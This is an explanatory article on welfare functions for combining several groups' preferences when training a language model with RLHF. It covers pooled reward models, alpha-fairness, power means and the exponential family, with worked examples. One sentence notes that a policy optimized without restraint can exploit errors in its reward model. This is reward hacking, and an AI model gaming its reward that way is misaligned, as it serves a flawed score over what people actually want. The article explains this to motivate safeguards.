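# Welfare functions between the average and the worst-off group in AI alignment: alpha-fairness, power means, generalized Gini and leximin

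## The problem: several groups, one model, one objective

Developers train a language model to raise a single number, but its users often want different things. One group may like long answers and another short ones, or two groups may disagree about what counts as a fair answer to a political question. When one model has to serve them all, someone must choose a rule that combines measures of each group's satisfaction into the number that training raises. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function, or welfare function for short.

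The two simplest welfare functions are the average (the utilitarian rule), which counts every group's satisfaction equally, and the minimum (the maximin rule), which counts only the worst-off group's. Several families of rules fall between them, with one adjustable parameter, inequality aversion, which sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to a worse-off group. These rules predate language models, and Chen and Hooker (2022) collect many of them from welfare economics and operations research in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*. Engineers use some of them to share bandwidth in telecommunication networks.

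### How training from human feedback works

The usual way to train a model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes fine-tuning on written demonstrations and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Disagreement between groups matters most in RLHF, because questions of tone, tact and political balance have no agreed correct answer.

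The first step produces the reference policy. A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference policy has learned from example answers written by people, but such examples are expensive, and for a quality like politeness no single answer is correct. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. A small group can supply these comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that about 40 contractors did so and agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

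These choices then have to become scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

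A reward model is a neural network that computes r. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and adjust the network until its scores fit the recorded choices. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

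This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change the fit. This is harmless with one reward model, but it is a problem for comparing one group's scores with another's.

In the last step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, however, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and maximize

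E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring response about seven times as often as the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the penalty is weak, an error that looks minor in the reward model can become a large one in the finished policy. This includes errors in how the reward model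 combines people's views.

### Why one reward model already combines the groups

The reward model does not receive the annotator's identity as an input. If two people disagree about a pair of responses, the Bradley–Terry fit treats their disagreement as noise around a common score. This is sometimes right, such as when one of them misread an answer. But if they want different things, the fit still produces one score per response, which combines their wishes in some way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

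Part of that rule is easy to write down. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, express the pooled preference as a weighted sum over groups,

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Σₖ ηₖ pₖ(y₁ preferred to y₂),

where pₖ is the preference probability within group k and ηₖ is that group's share of the feedback. A reward model for the pooled data aims at this mixture. A group that supplies 80% of the comparisons has 80% of the weight, whatever its share of the people who will later use the model. For this reason *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes the implicit rule that comes out of an unrepresentative pool of contractors from the preferences of society.

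A comparison records which response a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so pooling the groups' comparisons does not maximize average satisfaction weighted by each group's share of the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", something that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model free to give each response any score, the scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another candidate.

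Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as the Borda counts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A minority need that information to work out whether they can afford college. A reward model trained on the pooled preferences learns to favor answers that leave it out.

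In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give an example with two options, where 70% of users prefer the first by 1 unit of utility and the other 30% prefer the second by M units. If M = 10, the first option's average utility relative to the second is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so it is much worse on average. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, the majority picks it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons. The pooled reward model therefore gives it a slightly higher score. Raising M to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because the minority already picks the second option almost every time and cannot express a stronger preference in a comparison.

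Aouad and colleagues also derive the weights behind this effect for the special case where rewards are linear and the differences between responses are normally distributed. Each user's weight is then the average variance of that user's choices. The variance is 0.25 on a pair where the user is evenly torn, and less than 0.05 on a pair where the user picks the same side 95% of the time.

Pooling does not always go wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility when the variation between people is independent across responses and has the same well-behaved distribution for each. They add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda tends to favour widely acceptable responses over polarizing ones, which many designers would welcome. The problem is that nobody chose the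 rule, and the pipeline has no setting to adjust when the results are bad for some group.

A reward model's scores also do not show which pairs the annotators disagreed on. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they largely agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, so the reward model is not trained on the minority's choice at all.

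### Group utilities and welfare functions

The alternative to pooling is to estimate a separate reward for each group and then combine the rewards with an explicit rule. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* by keeping the group label on each comparison. In a small example, they show that pooling can hide a compromise that the separate rewards reveal. Someone must still decide which groups to include and how much weight each deserves before using their method, because a welfare function cannot supply those decisions.

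Group utility measures how well a response or a policy satisfies one group. In practice it is usually the output of that group's reward model, averaged over prompts and responses for a whole policy. With K groups, each policy has a list of utilities u = (u₁, …, u_K), and a welfare function W turns this list into one number. Training maximizes that number, with the KL penalty still in place.

The utilitarian objective is the average:

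W(u) = (u₁ + … + u_K) / K.

The sum gives the same ranking as the average if the number of groups is fixed. The plain version counts each group once, but a designer can also weight groups by size. Aouad and colleagues average over individual users. They justify this choice with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, and say that the additive form has dominated welfare analysis since then.

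The maximin objective is the utility of the worst-off group:

W(u) = min(u₁, …, u_K).

Chen and Hooker connect it with the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle accepts inequality only to the extent that it benefits the worst-off. Chakraborty and colleagues apply it to language models by training one policy to maximize the lowest group utility.

Halpern and colleagues give a simple example in which the utilitarian and maximin objectives rank two responses differently. One response is worth 2 to everybody. The other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, so the utilitarian objective ranks the responses equally, while the maximin objective ranks the first higher.

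Both objectives assume that a score of 0.5 means the same thing for every group. Training a separate reward model for each group does not guarantee this, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its comparisons unchanged.

### An example with three groups and three policies

Suppose three groups score three candidate policies on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Minimum |
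|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Policy A has the highest average and policy C the highest minimum. Policy B comes second on both measures, although many people would regard it as the sensible compromise.

Critics of the average usually object that it can leave a small group very badly off. A would still come first if group 3's score fell from 0.2 to 0.06. The usual objection to the minimum is that it counts only the worst-off group, so C would still beat B even if B gave groups 1 and 2 a perfect score. Chen and Hooker therefore reserve the pure minimum for cases where equity is the only concern.

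Moving from policy A to policy B takes a total of 0.4 from groups 1 and 2 and gives group 3 a gain of 0.25, so 1.6 units are lost for each unit gained. Moving from B to C takes another 0.4 from them, but group 3 gains only 0.05, so 8 units are lost for each unit gained. Maximizing the average rules out any move that loses more than one unit for each unit gained. Maximizing the minimum allows any loss to groups 1 and 2 in exchange for a gain to group 3, as long as group 3 remains the worst-off. A designer who would accept a ratio of 1.6 but not 8 wants policy B, and neither objective can represent that judgment.

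To fix this by giving group 3 a larger weight from the start, the designer would have to know in advance which group will lose, and that may change with the prompts or training data. A better rule would give extra weight to whichever group is badly off and let the designer set how much. The parameter that sets this is called inequality aversion, written α. At α = 0 the rule is the average, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum. The best-known family of such rules is alpha-fairness.

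## Alpha-fairness and power means

Under alpha-fairness, gains have diminishing returns: the better off a group already is, the less a further gain adds to the total. The rule maximizes

W(u) = Σₖ uₖ^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1,

and the sum of log uₖ when α = 1. Every utility has to be positive. With α = 2, for instance, each group contributes −1/u. Raising a group from 0.2 to 0.3 then adds 1.67 to the total, while raising a group from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.14. With α = 0 both gains add 0.1.

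At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. Subtracting the constant 1/(1 − α) from each group's term gives (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), which approaches log u as α approaches 1. The subtraction does not change which policy scores highest.

The power mean looks different. It raises each utility to a power p, takes the average, and then undoes the power:

M_p(u) = ((u₁^p + … + u_K^p) / K)^(1/p).

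At p = 0 the power mean is the geometric mean, (u₁ × … × u_K)^(1/K), which is the limit of the formula as p approaches 0.

If p = 1 − α, the two rules always rank policies in the same order. For p ≠ 0, alpha-fairness is S/p and the power mean is (S/K)^(1/p), where S = Σₖ uₖ^p. Both rise with S when p is positive and fall as S rises when p is negative. At p = 0, alpha-fairness is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, and the power mean is the geometric mean, which rises with that sum because it is the exponential of the average logarithm.

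The practical difference is that the power mean stays on the scale of the utilities. In the three-group example, policy A has utilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. With α = 2, it scores −7.2 under alpha-fairness and 0.42 as a power mean, and only the power mean is easy to compare with the groups' utilities.

Two values of α between the average at α = 0 and the minimum at infinity have their own names. At α = 1 the rule ranks policies by the product of the utilities, which economists call the Nash product and network engineers call proportional fairness. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) mentions traffic signal timing among its uses. At α = 2 the power mean is the harmonic mean, and maximizing it minimizes the sum of 1/u. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives the engineers' name for this case, minimum potential delay fairness. If all users send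 files of the same size and each user's utility is their transfer rate, then 1/u is proportional to the time the transfer takes, so the rule minimizes the total waiting time.

### Incomes and Internet traffic

The family comes from the study of incomes. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, treated inequality as formally equivalent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk, and is equally likely to end up with any of the incomes in a population, would accept a certain income below the average instead. The corresponding figure for a whole society is the equally distributed equivalent, which is the income that would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everyone had it. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes Atkinson's measure of inequality as the proportional difference between this figure and the average income.

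The equally distributed equivalent is the power mean. If every group had utility m, the alpha-fair total would be K · m^(1−α)/(1 − α). Setting this equal to the actual total and solving for m gives M_p with p = 1 − α. Policy A's power mean is 0.42 at α = 2, so a designer with this inequality aversion would value A the same as a policy that gave every group 0.42. Inequality puts this value 38% below A's average of 0.67. For policy B, with utilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.45, the gap is only 4%.

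Atkinson also applied the measure to international data and found that the ranking of countries depended heavily on the chosen level of inequality aversion. According to Aaberge et al. (2017), the article radically changed how economists think about measuring inequality, although Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

Engineers later used the same functions to divide up Internet capacity. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) wanted computers to share network links fairly while each set its own sending rate without help from the routers. In one of their examples, connection 1 runs over two links, while connections 2 and 3 use one of those links each. Max–min fairness, the engineers' version of maximin, protects connection 1 even though it takes up capacity on both links. Mo and Walrand say it is controversial which allocation is fair.

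Suppose that each link can carry 1 unit of traffic. If connection 1 gets x, the other two can have 1 − x each. Setting the derivative of the alpha-fair total to zero gives

x = 1 / (1 + 2^(1/α)).

Connection 1's share, x, is 0.33 at α = 1 and 0.41 at α = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as α grows. Total traffic is 2 − x, so it falls from 1.67 at α = 1 towards 1.5. As α approaches 0, total traffic approaches its maximum of 2 and connection 1 gets almost nothing.

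Mo and Walrand define fairness by a condition on changes. An allocation x* is fair if no feasible alternative x makes the following sum positive:

Σₖ pₖ (xₖ − xₖ*) / (xₖ*)^α,

where pₖ is a fixed weight for connection k. With α = 1 and equal weights, this adds up percentage changes, so a 10% gain for a slow connection outweighs a 9% loss for a fast one. Mo and Walrand prove that the allocation that meets this condition is also the one that maximizes the weighted alpha-fair total, and that it approaches the max–min fair allocation as α grows. Max–min fairness in their sense is stricter than a high minimum. It also requires that no connection could go faster without slowing down another that is no faster than itself.

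*Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) treats Atkinson's functions and Mo and Walrand's as one class. *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (2016) notes that they are nearly identical to isoelastic utility, a standard function in economics. *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness* (2012) lists the fairness of TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, as the case α = 2 with unequal weights.

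A reward model's score has no natural zero, unlike an income or a transmission rate, where 0 means no income or no traffic.

### Notation in the alignment literature

Papers on language models use α for different quantities. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used power means to rank consensus statements that a DeepMind language model wrote for groups of people who disagreed. Their α is inequality aversion. Zhong and colleagues write α = 1 for the utilitarian case, so their α corresponds to the exponent p. Xiong and Singh, who also study RLHF with several groups, use p for the exponent and α for the groups' weights. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, uses p for the exponent and w for the weights.

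| Source | Utilitarian case | Inequality aversion equals | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | α = 0 | α | none |
| Mo and Walrand | α → 0 | α | p is a list of weights |
| Cousins | p = 1 | 1 − p | w is a list of group weights, not rank weights |
| Zhong and colleagues | α = 1 | 1 − α | a larger α means less aversion |
| Xiong and Singh | p = 1 | 1 − p | α is a list of weights |

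Setting α = 1 can give the average in one of these papers and the Nash product in another.

### The weight each group gets

The derivative of the alpha-fair total with respect to group k's utility is uₖ^(−α). This is the group's implied weight, or how much a small gain for that group adds to the objective, per unit of utility gained. A group with half the utility of another has 2^α times the weight, which is 2 times at α = 1, 4 at α = 2 and 32 at α = 5.

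The power mean's derivative with respect to uₖ is (M_p/uₖ)^α / K, which gives the same ratios between groups. A group below the power mean gets more weight than the 1/K it would have under the average, and a group above it gets less.

These weights change as the groups' utilities change. At policy A, group 3 has a third of the total weight when α = 0, 69% when α = 1 and 91% when α = 2. At policy B, where its utility is closer to the others', its share is 55% when α = 2.

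The same ratio determines how much can acceptably be lost in a transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one. Economists compare such a transfer to carrying water in a leaky bucket. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* states that if group j is better off than group i, a small gain for i justifies a loss to j of up to (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units for each unit gained. When j has twice the utility of i, up to half of what j gives up may be lost at α = 1, three quarters at α = 2 and about 97% at α = 5.

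The exchange rate holds only for small transfers. As a large transfer proceeds, the gap narrows and the acceptable leakage shrinks, so comparing the transfer's total loss ratio with the initial exchange rate is a mistake.

### The three policies at different values of α

The table gives the power mean of each policy in the three-group example. Policy C gives every group 0.5, so its power mean is always 0.5.

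| α | Policy A (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | Policy B (0.7, 0.7, 0.45) | Policy C (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.604 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.591 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.263 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.506 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.212 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| ∞ | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

Policy A ranks highest for α below about 0.50, policy B from there to about 11.2, and policy C above that. B is therefore the best policy over most of the range a designer is likely to consider.

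The first switch can be checked against the exchange rates. Moving from A to B loses 1.6 units for each unit gained. At α = 0.5, the acceptable loss per unit gained is 2.1 units at A and 1.2 at B. The actual loss lies between the two, and over the whole move the welfare gain and loss almost cancel.

The second switch comes surprisingly late. Moving from B to C loses 8 units for each unit gained, and at α = 5 the acceptable loss at B is already 9.1 units. A small step towards C would therefore be an improvement, but the whole move is not, because it brings groups 1 and 2 level with group 3, where the acceptable loss is only 1 unit.

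Training can often find policies in between. A model might behave like B on some prompts and like C on others, so that each group's average utility lies between its values under the two policies. If the model can mix neighboring policies like this, the best choice shifts gradually as α rises instead of jumping. It stays at A until α reaches about 0.31, moves to B by about 1.06, and remains there until about 4.7. It then moves towards C without ever reaching it. At α = 11.2, where B and C tie as separate options, the best mixture is about 60% of the way from B to C.

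In this example, a designer would get the same policy with α = 1.5 as with α = 4, but different policies with α = 0.3 and α = 1.1. How much the exact value matters depends on which trade-offs the model can make.

### How slowly the rule approaches the minimum

A designer who wants the maximin objective might simply choose a large α. How large it has to be follows from a bound. Let m be the lowest utility and let p be negative, so that α is greater than 1. Then

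m ≤ M_p(u) ≤ K^(1/|p|) · m.

For the proof, let q = |p|, so that the power mean M_p is the average of the terms uₖ^(−q), raised to the power −1/q. No utility is smaller than m, so each term is at most m^(−q), and so is their average. Raising to the power −1/q reverses the inequality and gives M_p ≥ m. For the upper bound, the worst-off group alone contributes m^(−q) to the sum, so the average is at least m^(−q)/K. Raising to the power −1/q again reverses the inequality and gives M_p ≤ K^(1/q) · m.

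With three groups, the power mean is at most 3 times the minimum at α = 2, 1.32 times at α = 5 and 1.12 times at α = 11. It comes close to these limits when both other groups are far better off than the worst-off one, as in policy A.

The bound also shows when a higher minimum is sure to win. Suppose that one policy's minimum is r times another's, with r greater than 1. The first policy must have the higher power mean once r exceeds K^(1/|p|), which happens when

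α > 1 + log K / log r.

Policy C's minimum is 1.11 times policy B's, so with three groups C is guaranteed to rank above B when α exceeds 11.4. The ranking actually switches slightly earlier, at 11.2. If the minimums differed by just 1%, the guarantee would start at about α = 111. The number of groups matters less, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 100 groups and a 1% difference, the guarantee would start at about α = 464.

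A setting like α = 10 is therefore still some way from maximin. It can allow a slightly lower minimum in exchange for large gains elsewhere, which many designers would consider an advantage. A designer who wants the highest possible minimum would do better to maximize it directly.

### The axioms behind the family

Many other curves have diminishing returns, and neither the square root nor the logarithm is obviously better than the rest. The usual defense of alpha-fairness is that it follows from a short list of requirements. Bakker and colleagues rely on such a result when they choose it. Lan et al. (2010) gave an axiomatic treatment for network resources, and Cousins adapts to machine learning the axioms of cardinal welfare, a term used by the economist Hervé Moulin and others.

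The first condition on the list is monotonicity, which requires welfare to rise if one group gains and no group loses. This rules out scoring a policy by the average minus the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. Raising one group in policy C from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower that score from 0.5 to 0.23, although nobody is worse off. In its strict form, monotonicity also rules out the pure minimum, which does not rise when only a better-off group gains, so the minimum belongs to the family only as a limit.

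Symmetry requires that swapping the groups' names makes no difference, which excludes any rule that always favors a particular group. Cousins still allows weights for population size, provided that each group keeps its weight when the groups change places.

Continuity means that a tiny change in utility cannot suddenly reverse a ranking. Leximin violates continuity because it compares the worst-off groups first and the next groups only to break a tie. If one option gives the worst-off group 0.001 more utility than another, leximin ranks it higher, however much better the other option is for everyone else. Once that lead shrinks to zero, the ranking depends on the other groups.

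The next requirement is separability. If a group is equally satisfied with two policies, its level of satisfaction must not affect how the policies compare. Cousins calls this the independence of unconcerned agents. Generalized Gini rules fail it because they weight groups by their rank in satisfaction, and the unconcerned group's level can change the ranks of the others. With only two groups, separability adds nothing to monotonicity, so the argument needs at least three.

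Together, these four axioms imply that welfare is an increasing function of a sum, Σₖ f(uₖ), with the same increasing function f for every group. Scale invariance narrows the choice of f by requiring that the ranking stay the same when every group's utility is multiplied by the same positive number, as in converting all incomes from dollars to cents.

When f is smooth, the exchange rate between two groups is f′(uᵢ)/f′(uⱼ), where f′ is the slope of f. Scale invariance means that multiplying all utilities by the same factor cannot change this rate, so it can depend only on the ratio uᵢ/uⱼ. The slope must then be proportional to u^(−α) for some number α, which makes f a power function or a logarithm. Cousins calls the general result the Debreu–Gorman theorem. The exponential family fails this requirement because its exchange rate depends on the difference between two utilities, not their ratio.

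At this point α could still be negative, and the rule would then favor groups that are already well off. The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle excludes negative values. It concerns transfers of utility from one group to a worse-off group in which no utility is lost and the amount transferred is smaller than the gap between them. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) require such a transfer to increase welfare, which holds for p < 1, or α > 0. Cousins requires only that welfare not fall, so the average (α = 0) also satisfies the principle.

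Cousins adds two requirements that fix the units. Doubling every utility must double welfare, and welfare must be 1 if every group has utility 1. These requirements do not affect the ranking of policies, but only the power mean meets both of them among the formulas that produce the same ranking.

Cousins concludes from this that the power mean is effectively the only reasonable family. That is too strong, since a designer may have good grounds for rejecting either scale invariance or separability. Scale invariance makes sense only if the utility scale has a meaningful zero, because ratios of utilities depend on where zero is set. Separability excludes the view that a group's claim depends partly on how many others are worse off. The exponential family satisfies every requirement on the ranking except scale invariance. Generalized Gini rules satisfy every one except separability, provided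 their weights are positive and fall from the worst-off group to the best-off.

The axioms also leave α open, apart from its sign. The one well-known argument for a specific value is John Nash's 1950 derivation of the product rule, α = 1, as the solution to a bargaining problem between two people. The rule maximizes the product of the parties' gains uᵢ − dᵢ, where dᵢ is each party's starting point. As *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* points out, the derivation depends on a strong axiom that the parties' utilities are not comparable.

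When α = 1, multiplying one group's utilities by 10 adds the same constant, log 10, to every policy's score, so the best policy stays the same. Fan and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, and a developer who does not trust the relative scales of several reward models may find it attractive. But anyone who can compare the groups' utilities has no reason to accept scale invariance as an axiom, so Nash's argument gives them no support for α = 1 over other values.

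### Zero and negative utilities

Alpha-fairness is poorly behaved when a group's utility u approaches zero. The group's weight, u^(−α), grows without limit for any α > 0. The total stays finite for α between 0 and 1 but falls to minus infinity for α ≥ 1.

Cousins extends the power mean to utilities of zero by adding a small number to every utility and letting that number shrink to zero. For p ≤ 0, the result is 0 whenever any group has utility 0. A policy that gives two groups 0 and 0.9 then ties with one that gives them 0 and 0.1, so strict monotonicity fails. Fan and colleagues criticize the average with an example in which it ranks utilities of 10 and 0 above 4 and 4. The Nash product reverses that ranking, but it also ranks 0.01 and 0.01 above 10 and 0. This may be right if zero means starvation, but it is hard to defend if zero is just the lowest score on a questionnaire.

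Negative utilities cause worse errors. With α = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of a negative number. With α = 2, a group with utility 0.1 contributes −10 and a group with utility −0.1 contributes +10, so the formula counts pushing a group below zero as a large improvement. The Nash product has a similar flaw, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Utilities of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 have a product of 0.125, while utilities of 0.4 for all three groups have a product of only 0.064.

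These cases are not rare in RLHF, because a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point and can be negative.

One remedy is to measure harm, since many machine-learning losses, such as a group's average prediction error, are never negative. Cousins proposes minimizing a power mean of the groups' losses, called malfare. Setting the power p to 1 gives the average loss, and as p goes to infinity, malfare approaches the largest loss. When p is above 1, groups with larger losses get more weight. Cousins shows that this is a different family of objectives, because subtracting each loss from a constant and then maximizing a power mean of the results does not, in general, reproduce the same trade-offs.

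Another remedy is to add a constant. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) train several agents together and weight each agent's part of the training signal by 1/(ν + V)^α, where V is the agent's expected total reward and ν is a positive constant that keeps the denominator above zero. An agent with a high expected reward then has less influence on the next update.

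The constant added for numerical safety also changes the groups' relative weights. Adding 1 to every utility in policy A reduces the ratio of group 1's utility to group 3's from 4.5 to 1.6. With α = 2, this lowers group 3's weight from 20 times group 1's to 2.5 times. Cousins proves that as the constant grows without limit, every power mean with a finite p ranks policies more and more like the average.

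## The exponential family, and what preference data can measure

Power functions and logarithms break down on zero or negative utilities. The exponential function accepts any number, and a third family of welfare functions uses it instead:

W_κ(u) = −(1/κ) log((exp(−κu₁) + … + exp(−κu_K)) / K) for κ > 0.

Here κ is inequality aversion. A group with lower utility has a larger term exp(−κu), so the worst-off group contributes most to the sum, and the minus sign turns a larger sum into lower welfare. The logarithm and the division by κ return the result to the scale of the utilities. W_κ equals m when every group has utility m, so it is this family's equally distributed equivalent.

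Economists call these rules Kolm–Pollak orderings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, trace them to work by Kolm in 1969 and Pollak in 1971. Machine-learning researchers know the formula as log-sum-exp. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it to combine reward models in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, where their parameter α equals −κ in our notation.

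As κ approaches 0, W_κ approaches the average, because exp(−κu) is then close to 1 − κu. For large κ it approaches the lowest utility, m, and a bound shows how quickly:

m ≤ W_κ(u) ≤ m + (log K)/κ.

The proof is the same as for the power mean, with exp(−κu) in place of u^(−q). If one policy's minimum is higher than another's by δ, the first policy therefore ranks higher whenever κ exceeds (log K)/δ.

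| κ | Policy A (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | Policy B (0.7, 0.7, 0.45) | Policy C (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.602 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.408 | 0.579 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.310 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| ∞ | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

The best policy changes from A to B at κ = 0.99 and from B to C at κ = 21.8. Under alpha-fairness, the same changes happen at α = 0.50 and α = 11.2. These values are about half as large because the exponential rule behaves like alpha-fairness with α = κu near a utility of u, and the utilities in this example are mostly around 0.5.

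Planners use this family to decide where to put public facilities. In *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024), each resident's "utility" is the distance they travel, and one parameter moves the objective from the average distance to the longest one. The parameter is negative because shorter distances are better.

### Group weights and an imaginary adversary

The derivative of W_κ with respect to group k's utility is

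exp(−κuₖ) / (exp(−κu₁) + … + exp(−κu_K)).

These implied weights add up to 1. At policy A, group 3 has a third of the weight when κ = 0, 67% when κ = 2 and 94% when κ = 5.

The same weights are the answer to a different problem. Imagine an adversary who chooses the group weights q₁, …, q_K so as to make the weighted average utility as low as possible. The weights must add up to 1, and the adversary pays a cost for moving away from equal weights. If the cost is the KL divergence from equal weights, divided by κ, the lowest total the adversary can reach is exactly W_κ:

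W_κ(u) = min over q of [Σₖ qₖuₖ + (1/κ) KL(q ‖ uniform)].

To derive this, let q* be the implied weights and Z the sum in their denominator, so that log qₖ* = −κuₖ − log Z. Then for any weights q,

KL(q ‖ q*) = Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + κ Σₖ qₖuₖ + log Z.

Since KL(q ‖ uniform) = Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + log K, dividing by κ and rearranging gives

Σₖ qₖuₖ + (1/κ) KL(q ‖ uniform) = W_κ(u) + (1/κ) KL(q ‖ q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so the adversary's best choice is q*, which makes the total W_κ(u).

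At policy A with κ = 5, the adversary puts 94% of the weight on group 3. This lowers the weighted average from 0.67 to 0.24, and adding the penalty of 0.17 for moving the weights gives 0.41. With a small κ, the penalty keeps the adversary near equal weights, so the result is close to the average. With a very large κ, there is almost no penalty for moving the weights, so nearly all of the weight goes to the worst-off group.

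This gives κ a meaning that does not depend on a moral view about inequality. A developer who is unsure which groups will use the model most can treat κ as a measure of how wrong the assumed mix of users might be. If the groups differ in size, their population shares can replace the equal weights.

### Absolute and relative inequality aversion

The largest acceptable loss to group j for each unit gained by a worse-off group i is exp(κ(uⱼ − uᵢ)), which depends only on the gap between their utilities. With κ = 5 and a gap of 0.2, this loss is 2.7 units, whether the utilities are 0.2 and 0.4 or 0.7 and 0.9. Under alpha-fairness with α = 2, it is 4 units in the first case and 1.65 in the second.

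Economists call the inequality aversion in the exponential family absolute and that in alpha-fairness relative. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) classifies Kolm's inequality measure as absolute and Atkinson's as relative. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) states that Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent is scale invariant and the Kolm–Pollak one is translation invariant. On the relative view, inequality stays the same if everyone's income doubles and falls if everyone receives a raise of the same amount. On the absolute view, doubling incomes increases inequality because the gaps double, while an equal raise leaves it unchanged.

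The exponential family follows from the same axioms as alpha-fairness, with shift invariance in place of scale invariance. Shift invariance means that adding the same constant to every group's utility does not change the ranking, so the exchange rate f′(uᵢ)/f′(uⱼ) can depend only on the difference between the two utilities. It follows that f′(u) must be proportional to exp(−κu).

The drawback of shift invariance is that κ depends on the unit of measurement. If a developer replaces scores from 0 to 1 with scores from 0 to 10, κ must be divided by 10 to keep the same ranking. A value of κ that works well with one set of reward models may therefore be far too high or too low with another. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024), a study of access to supermarkets, handles this by rescaling the chosen level of aversion to the distances in its data.

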